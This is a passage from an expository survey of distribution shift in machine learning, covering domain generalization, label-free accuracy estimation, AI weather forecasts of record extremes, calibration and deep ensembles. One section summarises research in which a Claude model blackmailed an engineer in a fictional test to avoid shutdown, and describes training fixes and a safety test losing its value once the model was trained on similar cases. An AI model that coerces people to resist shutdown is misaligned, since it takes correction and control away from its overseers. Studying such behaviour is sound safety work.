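By then, researchers had proposed many methods for training on data from several domains, such as several hospitals, in the hope that the model would also work in a new one. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) pools the domains and minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead gives extra weight to the domains with the largest errors. CORAL also trains the network to produce internal features with the same mean and covariance in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain, which should keep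 the model from relying on shortcuts whose meaning varies between hospitals.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ordinary training with eight domain generalization methods on the seven image datasets in their testbed, DomainBed. They held out one domain at a time, tried 20 random choices of settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the state of the art on every dataset. On four datasets it also beat the best averages in earlier papers, by 0.8 to 2 points. Those margins are weaker evidence than the comparison within DomainBed, because on some of these datasets they used a larger network than most earlier work had.

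Much of the earlier confusion came from how researchers chose settings, such as the strength of a penalty. A developer has no labelled data from the new domain to guide this choice, but some papers did not explain how they made it and may have used the test data. One legitimate approach is to hide each training hospital in turn, train on the others, and keep the settings with the best average accuracy on the hidden ones. This assumes that the new hospital resembles one drawn from the same population as the training hospitals. A follow-up paper, *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022), argues that the special methods succeed or fail largely by how they balance fit to the training data against the complexity of the model. It recommends ordinary training with a penalty on complexity, tuned on hidden domains. Settings tuned only on familiar data may extrapolate badly.

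A year after DomainBed, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a pattern that seemed to make the drop predictable. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on unfamiliar data against its accuracy on familiar data. On many shifts the points fell close to a straight line after a rescaling:

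$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Suppose one older model scores 80% on familiar data and 70% at a new site, and another scores 90% and 80%. The line through their transformed accuracies predicts that a new model scoring 95% on familiar data will score about 86.5% at the new site.

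The line often fit very closely, explaining 99.6% of the variance across 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected copy of the test set and 98.4% across 162 satellite-image models. Longer training, more data of the same kind or a larger network moved models along the same line. A developer still needs labels from the new site to fit the line, but testing a few older models there may be enough to forecast how the next one will do.

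But the line fails on some shifts. In the WILDS tumour dataset, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The pattern also broke down when Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to small photographs, though it held when they added fog. In genetics, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure from a person's DNA. All performed similarly on British test data, and their ranking there correlated at only 0.135 with their ranking on people from other backgrounds.

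The 50 copies of ResNet-50 don't contradict the line in the same way, because their accuracies on familiar data were so close together that even a perfect line would predict almost no difference between them. The line can help compare a weak model with a strong one, but not choose between models with nearly equal test scores. A close fit on one shift is also no reason to expect a close fit on another.

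### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels from a new site can be slow or expensive to get, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from the inputs alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proposes average thresholded confidence. The developer first finds a threshold $t$ such that the share of familiar cases with confidence below $t$ equals the error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate:

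$$\widehat{\text{err}}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c_i < t]$$

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 familiar scans wrong. If exactly 100 of those scans have confidence below 62%, the method sets the threshold at 62%. If 230 of 1,000 scans from a new hospital then fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy there is 77%. The method matches only the totals, so the scans below the threshold may not be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

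The paper reports that the method predicted accuracy precisely in its experiments, but notes that the correct threshold for the new data may differ from the old one. The method is least reliable when the classifier's confidence no longer reflects its accuracy. For example, if the classifier is confidently wrong about images from a new scanner, few scans will fall below the 62% threshold and the estimate will be too high.

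Another approach is to train several models and count how often they disagree. When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share $d$ of cases and have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

This minimum requires no assumption about the shift. D'Amour and colleagues measured disagreement between copies of ResNet-50 and between copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection. They used ImageNet and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

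| Network | Photographs | Disagreement | Minimum error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 16.0% | 8.0% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.5% | 74.1% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 6.4% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 25.3% | 12.7% | 48.0% |

Disagreement rose with error, so a developer could have used it to tell that something was wrong. But the minimum error it implies is far below the actual error, because the copies often make the same mistake. A developer who assumed that the ratio of error to disagreement stays the same on new data would predict accuracies on ObjectNet of 23% for ResNet-50 and 45% for BiT. The true figures were 26% and 52%. These predictions are reasonable, but ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, and the copies already disagreed more often on ordinary photographs from those classes.

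Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose two hospitals have exactly the same images, but the classifier is always right at the first and always wrong at the second. Its confidence scores and its disagreement with any other model are the same at both, so every label-free method must give both hospitals the same accuracy estimate. The true accuracies are 100% and 0%, so the estimate is wrong by at least 50 percentage points at one of them. Labelled data from a familiar hospital do not help, because they are compatible with either case.

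Conditional shift produces milder versions of this. Suppose two hospitals have different standards for an enlarged heart, and 15% of hearts fall between them. A classifier that labels all of those hearts correctly by the first hospital's standard will mislabel them at the second, where its accuracy will be 15 points lower.

Under covariate shift the old labels remain valid, so the developer can reuse them by giving more weight to the cases that are more common at the new site:

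$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w(x)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) = y]\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of patients under 65, who make up 80% of the old data, and for 70% of older patients. Its overall accuracy is 86%. If half the patients at a new hospital are in the older group and the two age groups are otherwise unchanged, its accuracy there will be 80%. The formula also requires the old data to contain every kind of input found at the new hospital. If a new scanner produces images unlike any in the old data, $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero and there are no old cases to reweight. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly say that choosing a model's settings always requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data.

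A developer who can label even a modest random sample from the new site doesn't need the assumptions behind label-free estimates. With 200 labelled cases and an observed accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. Label-free estimates are more useful for deciding which sites to sample first.

### Forecasting record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a good place to study extrapolation because forecasts can be checked within days. Physics-based models calculate the future state of the atmosphere from equations. Most AI models instead learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations.

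*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It counted an event as a record if it was more extreme than anything in the ERA5 data for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though neighbouring places often set records in the same heatwave or storm. Over all days, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But on the records, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time.

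The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the previous record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near that record. The models tended to err on the same events, so agreement between them would have been a poor guide to their accuracy.

Critics object that the comparison favours HRES. Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 95°F or 105°F with equal chance, and the record is 103°F. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the mean, 100°F, so it will never forecast a record. HRES simulates one possible outcome, so it might forecast 105°F half the time. It would then catch half of the records, but half of its record forecasts would be false alarms. A score computed only on days when a record was broken does not count those false alarms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this and ran further checks, including one on events that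 both GraphCast and HRES had forecast as records. HRES still did better.

Zhang then joined a second group to study how much the choice of score matters. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models on records in 2022. These are their results for heat, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead:

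| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally came first when Biegert and colleagues scored only record-breaking days, but it came last at longer lead times when they used a score that also counts false alarms. That score has its own bias, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A third approach recalibrates each model's forecasts before scoring them, to measure how much information they contain. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used this approach and found that the operational version of GraphCast generally beat HRES on monthly records, while Pangu-Weather beat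 it mainly on wind and low pressure.

Forecasting the mean explains why the AI models predict too few records, but it probably doesn't explain everything Zhang and colleagues found. In the example, when the temperature reaches 105°F, the mean forecast is 5°F too low. The single simulation is also 5°F too low on average, because it is exactly right half the time and 10°F too low the other half. Averaging alone should therefore not make the AI models underestimate records by more than HRES does. For heat, some of the difference may arise because HRES tends to forecast too many records. For cold and wind, HRES forecast about as many records as occurred, so it remains plausible that the AI models really do extrapolate poorly. HRES may also score slightly better when researchers check forecasts against weather analyses that its own system helped produce.

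Newer AI models that forecast many possible outcomes instead of one mean now predict record heat better than physical simulations do. Zhang and colleagues had expected them to have similar trouble with records, since they learn from the same history. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's set of 50 physical simulations over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than all 50 physical simulations, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. The AI probabilities were also better calibrated. Record heat occurred 48% more often than the physical simulations predicted, but only slightly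 less often than the AI models predicted.

The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's operational analysis, which had 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 had 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the physical simulations had better Brier scores for records at some lead times. Against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models led again, by 7–19% at about three days ahead, although about half of the station records were hotter than anything in the AI forecasts. The study gives forecasters good reason to use the newer models for record heat, but it covers only one year and didn't test them on record cold, wind or rain. Wessel and colleagues also do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

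### What counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on almost everything

Weather that breaks a local record may be ordinary elsewhere. GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to forecast such an event when it resembles past extremes in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of that rainfall, uses "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record. Whether the Dubai rainfall was out-of-distribution depends on whether one compares it with Dubai's past or the world's.

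As training sets grow, it also becomes harder to know what they contain. Aurora, a large pretrained model of the Earth system, was trained on weather data for 2018 to 2020, which included some events that exceeded the records set up to 2017. Biegert and colleagues doubt that this changed their conclusions much.

Pretraining on a large, varied dataset often raises accuracy on unfamiliar data but doesn't eliminate the drop from familiar data. ResNet-50's accuracy fell 50 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet, while BiT's fell 34. Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models followed the same line as other models on satellite images but a different line on wildlife photographs. On the tumour images, pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital any more predictable.

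It is hard to find a subject that is absent from the training data of a language model trained on much of the internet, so it is more useful to ask how far a situation lies from the data that taught the model the behaviour in question. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses "out of distribution" in roughly this sense. The researchers' employer, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had found that Claude 4 would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations, but in the test the model acted on its own with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model fell back on what it had learned from its pretraining data, in which stories about AI systems that misbehave are common. In support of this explanation, they found that a Claude model misbehaved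 more often in a related test when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

They then compared ways of fixing the problem in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials on three such tests. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. Adding careful ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced it to about 1%. A very different dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, achieved the same with 3 million tokens.

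On a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour, training on scenarios like the test brought no reduction, while the advice data produced the best overall result. The effects of training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also carried over to situations unlike the documents. In another experiment, training on these documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

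The quality of the reasoning seems to matter at least as much as the choice of scenario. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step where Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the model still misbehaved in 19% of trials. The datasets differed in several ways, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of teaching principles. They also used mostly small and mid-sized Claude models and Anthropic's own tests.

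The results show that a safety test can lose its value when a model is trained on similar cases. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer who trains on cases like the test therefore needs to audit the model in different situations, kept out of training, to find out whether the improvement generalises.

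## Confidence scores from one network and from several

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation is the top softmax probability, which a classifier produces anyway. A developer who wants a better estimate can rescale that probability after training, choose a network with a different design, or average the predictions of several networks. Averaging can take five or ten times as much computation as using a single network, and methods that use more computation are not always better on unfamiliar data.

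### Why softmax confidence is often too high

Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 4, 2 and 1. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network's confidence in the first class is 84%.

Training tends to raise this figure. Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss on the training data, and once an answer is right, scaling up the scores reduces the loss further. If the first class is correct, doubling the scores to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 98% and cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02 without changing the answer. A large network can get nearly all its training cases right, so its confidence can keep rising after its accuracy on new cases has levelled off.

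In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed this in image classifiers and in Llama3-8B, a language model they fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 had its lowest calibration error after about 60 passes through the training data. By 200 passes, its accuracy had improved slightly but its calibration had worsened. Fully trained networks of this kind correctly classified 94.6% of CIFAR-10 images, with an ECE of 0.034, and 76.8% of CIFAR-100 images, with an ECE of 0.092. Training with a different loss function, focal loss, which gives less weight to cases the network already gets right with high confidence, reduced the ECE to 0.018 on both datasets and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

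### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training. It divides every score by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the scores 4, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 0.84, as before. At $T = 2$ they give probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The developer tries different temperatures on labelled cases held out from training and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. Dividing the scores by a positive constant never changes which is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

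The method fits only one number, so it needs few labelled cases and is hard to get wrong. But the developer chooses that number on familiar data and applies it to every input. Suppose $T = 2$ is right for sharp photographs, where answers with these scores are correct 63% of the time. A blurred photograph that produces the same scores also gets 63% confidence, even if answers about blurred photographs are correct only 40% of the time.

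### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input. If one feature of the input keeps growing, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the top two scores usually keeps widening.

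For example, let the scores for two classes be $0.3x$ and $0.1x$. The confidence in the first class is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2x}}$$

which is 88% at $x = 10$ and 99.995% at $x = 50$. If the training data only went up to $x = 10$, the network is most confident where it has no data at all. A temperature of 2 lowers the second figure to 99.3%, but confidence still approaches 100% further out.

Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that ReLU classifiers behave this way when the whole input is scaled up. Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits* (2021), proved a similar result for a single growing feature, provided the slopes of the class scores are all different and nonzero. They also showed that averaging several ReLU networks doesn't remove the problem. Each network's prediction settles at a fixed value, so the group's uncertainty measures, including the networks' disagreement, settle too, however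 extreme the input becomes.

These theorems describe what happens as an input moves arbitrarily far from the training data. A photograph cannot do this because pixel values have a fixed range, but a blood-test result in the wrong units can be a hundred times too large. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether their results extend to GELU, a smoother activation function common in language models.

### Single networks with a different design

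An evidential network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the class probabilities. One can read the parameters as counts of evidence for each class. Counts of 2 and 2 give each class a 50% chance, and so do counts of 200 and 200, but the small counts indicate little evidence. One pass through the network therefore gives both a prediction and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

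Gillis and Trappenberg list three known weaknesses: the results depend heavily on the regulariser (a penalty on unwarranted evidence), the scale of the evidence is hard to calibrate, and the networks tend to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. A common training loss, the expected squared error under a Dirichlet distribution, helps explain the first two. It equals the squared error of the distribution's mean plus the distribution's variance. Larger counts shrink the variance, so the network can lower its loss by reporting more evidence even when the data don't support it. Only the penalty limits the counts, and the developer chooses its strength.

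Distance-aware networks are designed to become less certain as inputs move away from the training data. One of them, SNGP, limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink distances, so that unusual inputs also have unusual internal features. Its last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, which becomes less certain far from the features it was trained on. Gillis and Trappenberg rate it among the strongest single-network methods, with calibration close to an ensemble's for little more computation than one ordinary prediction. They also cite evidence that estimates from related networks are sensitive to architecture and training procedure. A developer would need to check that distances between internal features still reflect how unusual an input is for the network and data at hand.

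### Averaging several networks

Another approach runs the same input through $M$ networks that all fit the training data, and averages their probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian networks and deep ensembles obtain the parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ in different ways.

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run each input through the network many times. Each run switches off different units, so the predictions vary slightly. This method requires training and storing only one network, but the computation grows with the number of runs. Because all the runs use the same weights, their predictions are often similar, and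 the spread between them can understate epistemic uncertainty.

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the weights before training. The prior is often a bell curve centred on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the training answers under each setting of the weights, to give the posterior:

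$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The prediction is an average over the posterior, so weight settings that fit the data better count for more. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) instead draws samples from the posterior by simulating a particle that moves across it. HMC approximates the posterior more accurately than variational inference but requires far more computation.

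To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains $M$ copies of a network on the same data from different random starting weights. This takes $M$ times as much storage and $M$ times as much computation for training and prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Fort and colleagues, who found that copies with different starting weights reach distinct solutions, while dropout and variational inference mostly explore the area around a single solution.

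An ensemble that averages its members' predictions never has a worse Brier score than its members have on average, though it may do worse than the best one. Suppose one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a second gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the first class is correct. Summed over both classes, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82. The averaged prediction, 50% for each class, scores 0.50. The gain of 0.32 is the variance of the members' predictions, which is never negative, and it would be the same if the second class were correct.

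Averaging also lowers confidence, because the top probability of the average cannot exceed the average of the members' top probabilities. In the example, the top probability falls from 90% to 50%. This helps when the members are overconfident, but it can make an ensemble of well-calibrated members underconfident. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the apparent advantage of ensembles narrows once the members are calibrated. It is safer to average the predictions first and then choose a temperature for the average.

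With $M$ predictions, the developer can also split the total entropy into the members' average entropy (the aleatoric part) and their disagreement, or mutual information (the epistemic part). For the two networks above, the total is 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Each member's entropy is 0.33 nats, which leaves 0.37 nats of disagreement. Two members that both gave 0.5 and 0.5 would have the same total but no disagreement.

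### The first large test under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, using 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, at five strengths. The ensembles had ten members, and Monte Carlo dropout averaged 128 runs. The researchers chose the temperature using clean images. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across the corrupted versions.

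| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method's calibration and accuracy deteriorated as the damage increased, but the ensembles' deteriorated least. Temperature scaling worked well on lightly damaged images and showed its weakness only as the damage increased. Its ECE at the lower quartile on CIFAR-10 was 0.022, better than the ensembles' 0.031. The ensembles also had the best Brier scores on both datasets. Dropout's median Brier score on ImageNet was 0.754, slightly worse than plain softmax's 0.733, even though its ECE was less than half of softmax's.

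Results on other kinds of data were more mixed. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues created shift by replacing some of the categories in each record with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse on this data, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once more than 60% of the values were random. Variational inference was the most robust method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but failed on the advertising data. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed ten known classes with 60 unknown ones, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

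In the same study, most of the benefit of an ensemble came from its first five members. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium or strong levels of damage. Ovadia and colleagues took this as a sign that having more parameters doesn't by itself explain ensembles' calibration.

### Why a nearly exact Bayesian network did worse

The poor results of Bayesian networks might have come from crude approximations. To test this, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 512 specialised processors. Their CIFAR-10 run used as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. On familiar images, the resulting network had better accuracy and log loss than an ensemble of 50 networks. On corrupted images, it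 was the worst method they tried, and under heavy corruption a single ordinary network did better. On the most pixelated images, it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain the failure with the corners of handwritten digits. In MNIST the corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products. For a corner pixel the product is always zero, so the training data contain no information about $w_i$, and Bayes' rule leaves its distribution unchanged:

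$$p(w_i \mid D) = p(w_i)$$

Every network drawn from the posterior therefore has random weights on the corner pixels. These do no harm until noise or fog makes the corners brighter. If 100 such pixels rise from 0 to 0.5 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.3, the unit's input shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$, which affects the later layers. These random shifts would cancel in the average if the model were linear in its weights, but they don't in a neural network because a ReLU removes negative inputs and keeps positive ones.

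Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights. Corner weights do nothing to reduce the training error, so the penalty shrinks them to zero, and the corners don't affect the network's output even when they light up. The same is true of each member of a deep ensemble. Without the penalty, the corner weights would stay at their random starting values, so developers should not leave it out.

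The argument also applies to any other weighted sum of inputs that is constant throughout the training data. In photographs, some combinations of neighbouring pixels hardly vary. Noise disturbs these patterns, while rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them. As this would suggest, the Bayesian networks were most competitive on rotated and shifted digits. When fog was added, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

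Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues then changed the prior so that weights start close to zero in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on many shifts, though ordinary training still did better on images with altered contrast. They could test only small networks because HMC requires so much computation. The experiments show that a more exact posterior can be less robust when the prior is poorly suited to later inputs.

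### An ensemble or one larger network

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) challenges the idea that ensembles have a special advantage under distribution shift. The paper compares an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network that performs about equally well. The two had nearly identical Brier scores on CIFAR-10, and both scored about 0.21 on a newly collected version of the test set. Both models also improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

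They then used 137 single models for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet to check whether ensembles follow the straight-line relationship that Miller and colleagues had found between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single models, so an ensemble's gain in accuracy on unfamiliar data was about what its accuracy on familiar data would predict. The same held for log loss, the Brier score and a squared version of calibration error, and combining different architectures did not change the result.

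This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' study, in which widening the network didn't help. But Ovadia's group doubled the network's width without checking whether it then performed as well as the ensemble on familiar data, while Abe's group compared models that performed equally well on such data. A larger network can replace an ensemble if it can be trained to perform as well, which Abe and colleagues concede is not always straightforward. They regard ensembling as a dependable way to improve a network, but found no reason to prefer an ensemble to a single network of equal performance.

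Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the benefit of an ensemble depends on the task. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), deep ensembles again had the best accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10 and on its most heavily corrupted version. A single ResNet-18 classified 55.8% of the corrupted images correctly, with an ECE of 0.32, so plain softmax confidence remains unreliable under strong shift. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño and found that no single network of the same design could match them. This is consistent with the result from Abe and colleagues, whose single network was larger than the ensemble's members.

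Gains were much smaller on graphs, which represent data as points and links, such as papers and the citations between them. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) compared ensembles of five networks with single networks by the probability they gave to the correct answers. Ensembles typically raise this probability by about 20% on standard image benchmarks, but they raised it by less than 1% on graph classification tasks. Ensembles of ten did almost the same as ensembles of five, and the gains were no larger under covariate shift. A developer who works with graphs would probably do better to spend the money for extra networks on something else.

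When ensembles help, five to ten members usually provide most of the gain. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) trained 20 networks to identify stages of sleep and drew from these 100 random ensembles of each size from one to 15. Balanced accuracy across the stages improved little beyond ten members.

Even five copies of a large model may take too much memory and compute, so researchers have tried having ensemble members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble gives every member the same weight matrix, multiplied by a simple pattern specific to that member. On CIFAR-10, the members behaved almost like a single network. The method did better on tabular data. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), it made the best predictions on a shifted version of Adult, a set of census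 records. Before relying on an ensemble with shared weights, a developer should check how often its members disagree.

The fairest test compares an ensemble with the best single network possible on the same budget, each with its own temperature. It uses data from a hospital, scanner or year absent from both models' training data. If the budget allows only one network, temperature scaling is still worthwhile because it takes very little compute and usually improves confidence scores on familiar data. However, its results on familiar data are a poor guide to how it will perform under a large shift.

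### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be measured apart?

An ensemble's disagreement would be especially useful if it isolated epistemic uncertainty, because a developer could then collect more data where disagreement is high and accept the remaining uncertainty elsewhere. Earlier evidence suggests that it doesn't, since the aleatoric and epistemic estimates often rank inputs in nearly the same order. Kirchhof and colleagues found that the epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as the aleatoric ones did, although such disagreement is a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty.

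Abe and colleagues ran a more direct test with 13 ensembles. The members of an ensemble disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but they were also individually less certain about those images. When the researchers compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for both. In these ensembles, disagreement added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar beyond the members' own uncertainty.

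*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) defends the estimates against part of this criticism. In many datasets, the ambiguous inputs are also the ones that are hard to learn, as with a blurred photograph of a rare bird. If the two kinds of uncertainty rise together, accurate estimates of them must be correlated, so a high correlation alone does not prove that the method has failed. But the paper also found that the correlation depends on how the model is trained. In one experiment, the correlation between an epistemic estimate and aleatoric uncertainty was 0.985 for a pretrained model and 0.312 for a model trained from scratch. The paper describes the two kinds of uncertainty in the pretrained model as almost fully conflated.

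Tests that change the data avoid the problem of interpreting a correlation. If epistemic estimates work, they should rise when the inputs become less familiar. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* tested this on three tabular datasets, using cases from the tails of the distribution. For all the methods, including deep ensembles, measured epistemic uncertainty rose substantially on speech sounds but barely changed on census records or breast cancer cases.

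An ensemble's epistemic estimate also depends on how well calibrated its members are. Suppose the two networks from the earlier example, which give 0.9 and 0.1 to opposite classes, are both overconfident. A temperature of 2.6 changes their predictions to about 0.7 and 0.3. The total entropy is still 0.69 nats, but the disagreement falls from 0.37 to 0.08, even though the data and each network's preferred class are unchanged. *JUCAL* adjusts an ensemble with two constants, one aimed mainly at aleatoric uncertainty and the other mainly at epistemic uncertainty, and notes that no calibration method can change one without also affecting the other.

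An ordinary deep ensemble also covers only some of the reasons a model might be wrong. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes variation due to the randomness of training from variation due to which data were collected. All members of an ordinary ensemble learn from the same data, so they differ only because of the randomness of training. The paper still uses mutual information because it has worked well in practice for choosing which cases to label next and for finding mistakes.

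To test whether the epistemic estimate helps in choosing data to label, a developer can label one batch of cases on which the networks disagree strongly and another batch of the same size chosen at random. The developer then retrains on each batch and compares the errors on a separate test set. If the high-disagreement batch doesn't reduce errors more than the random one, the estimate isn't worth computing for this purpose.

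## Prediction intervals with a coverage guarantee

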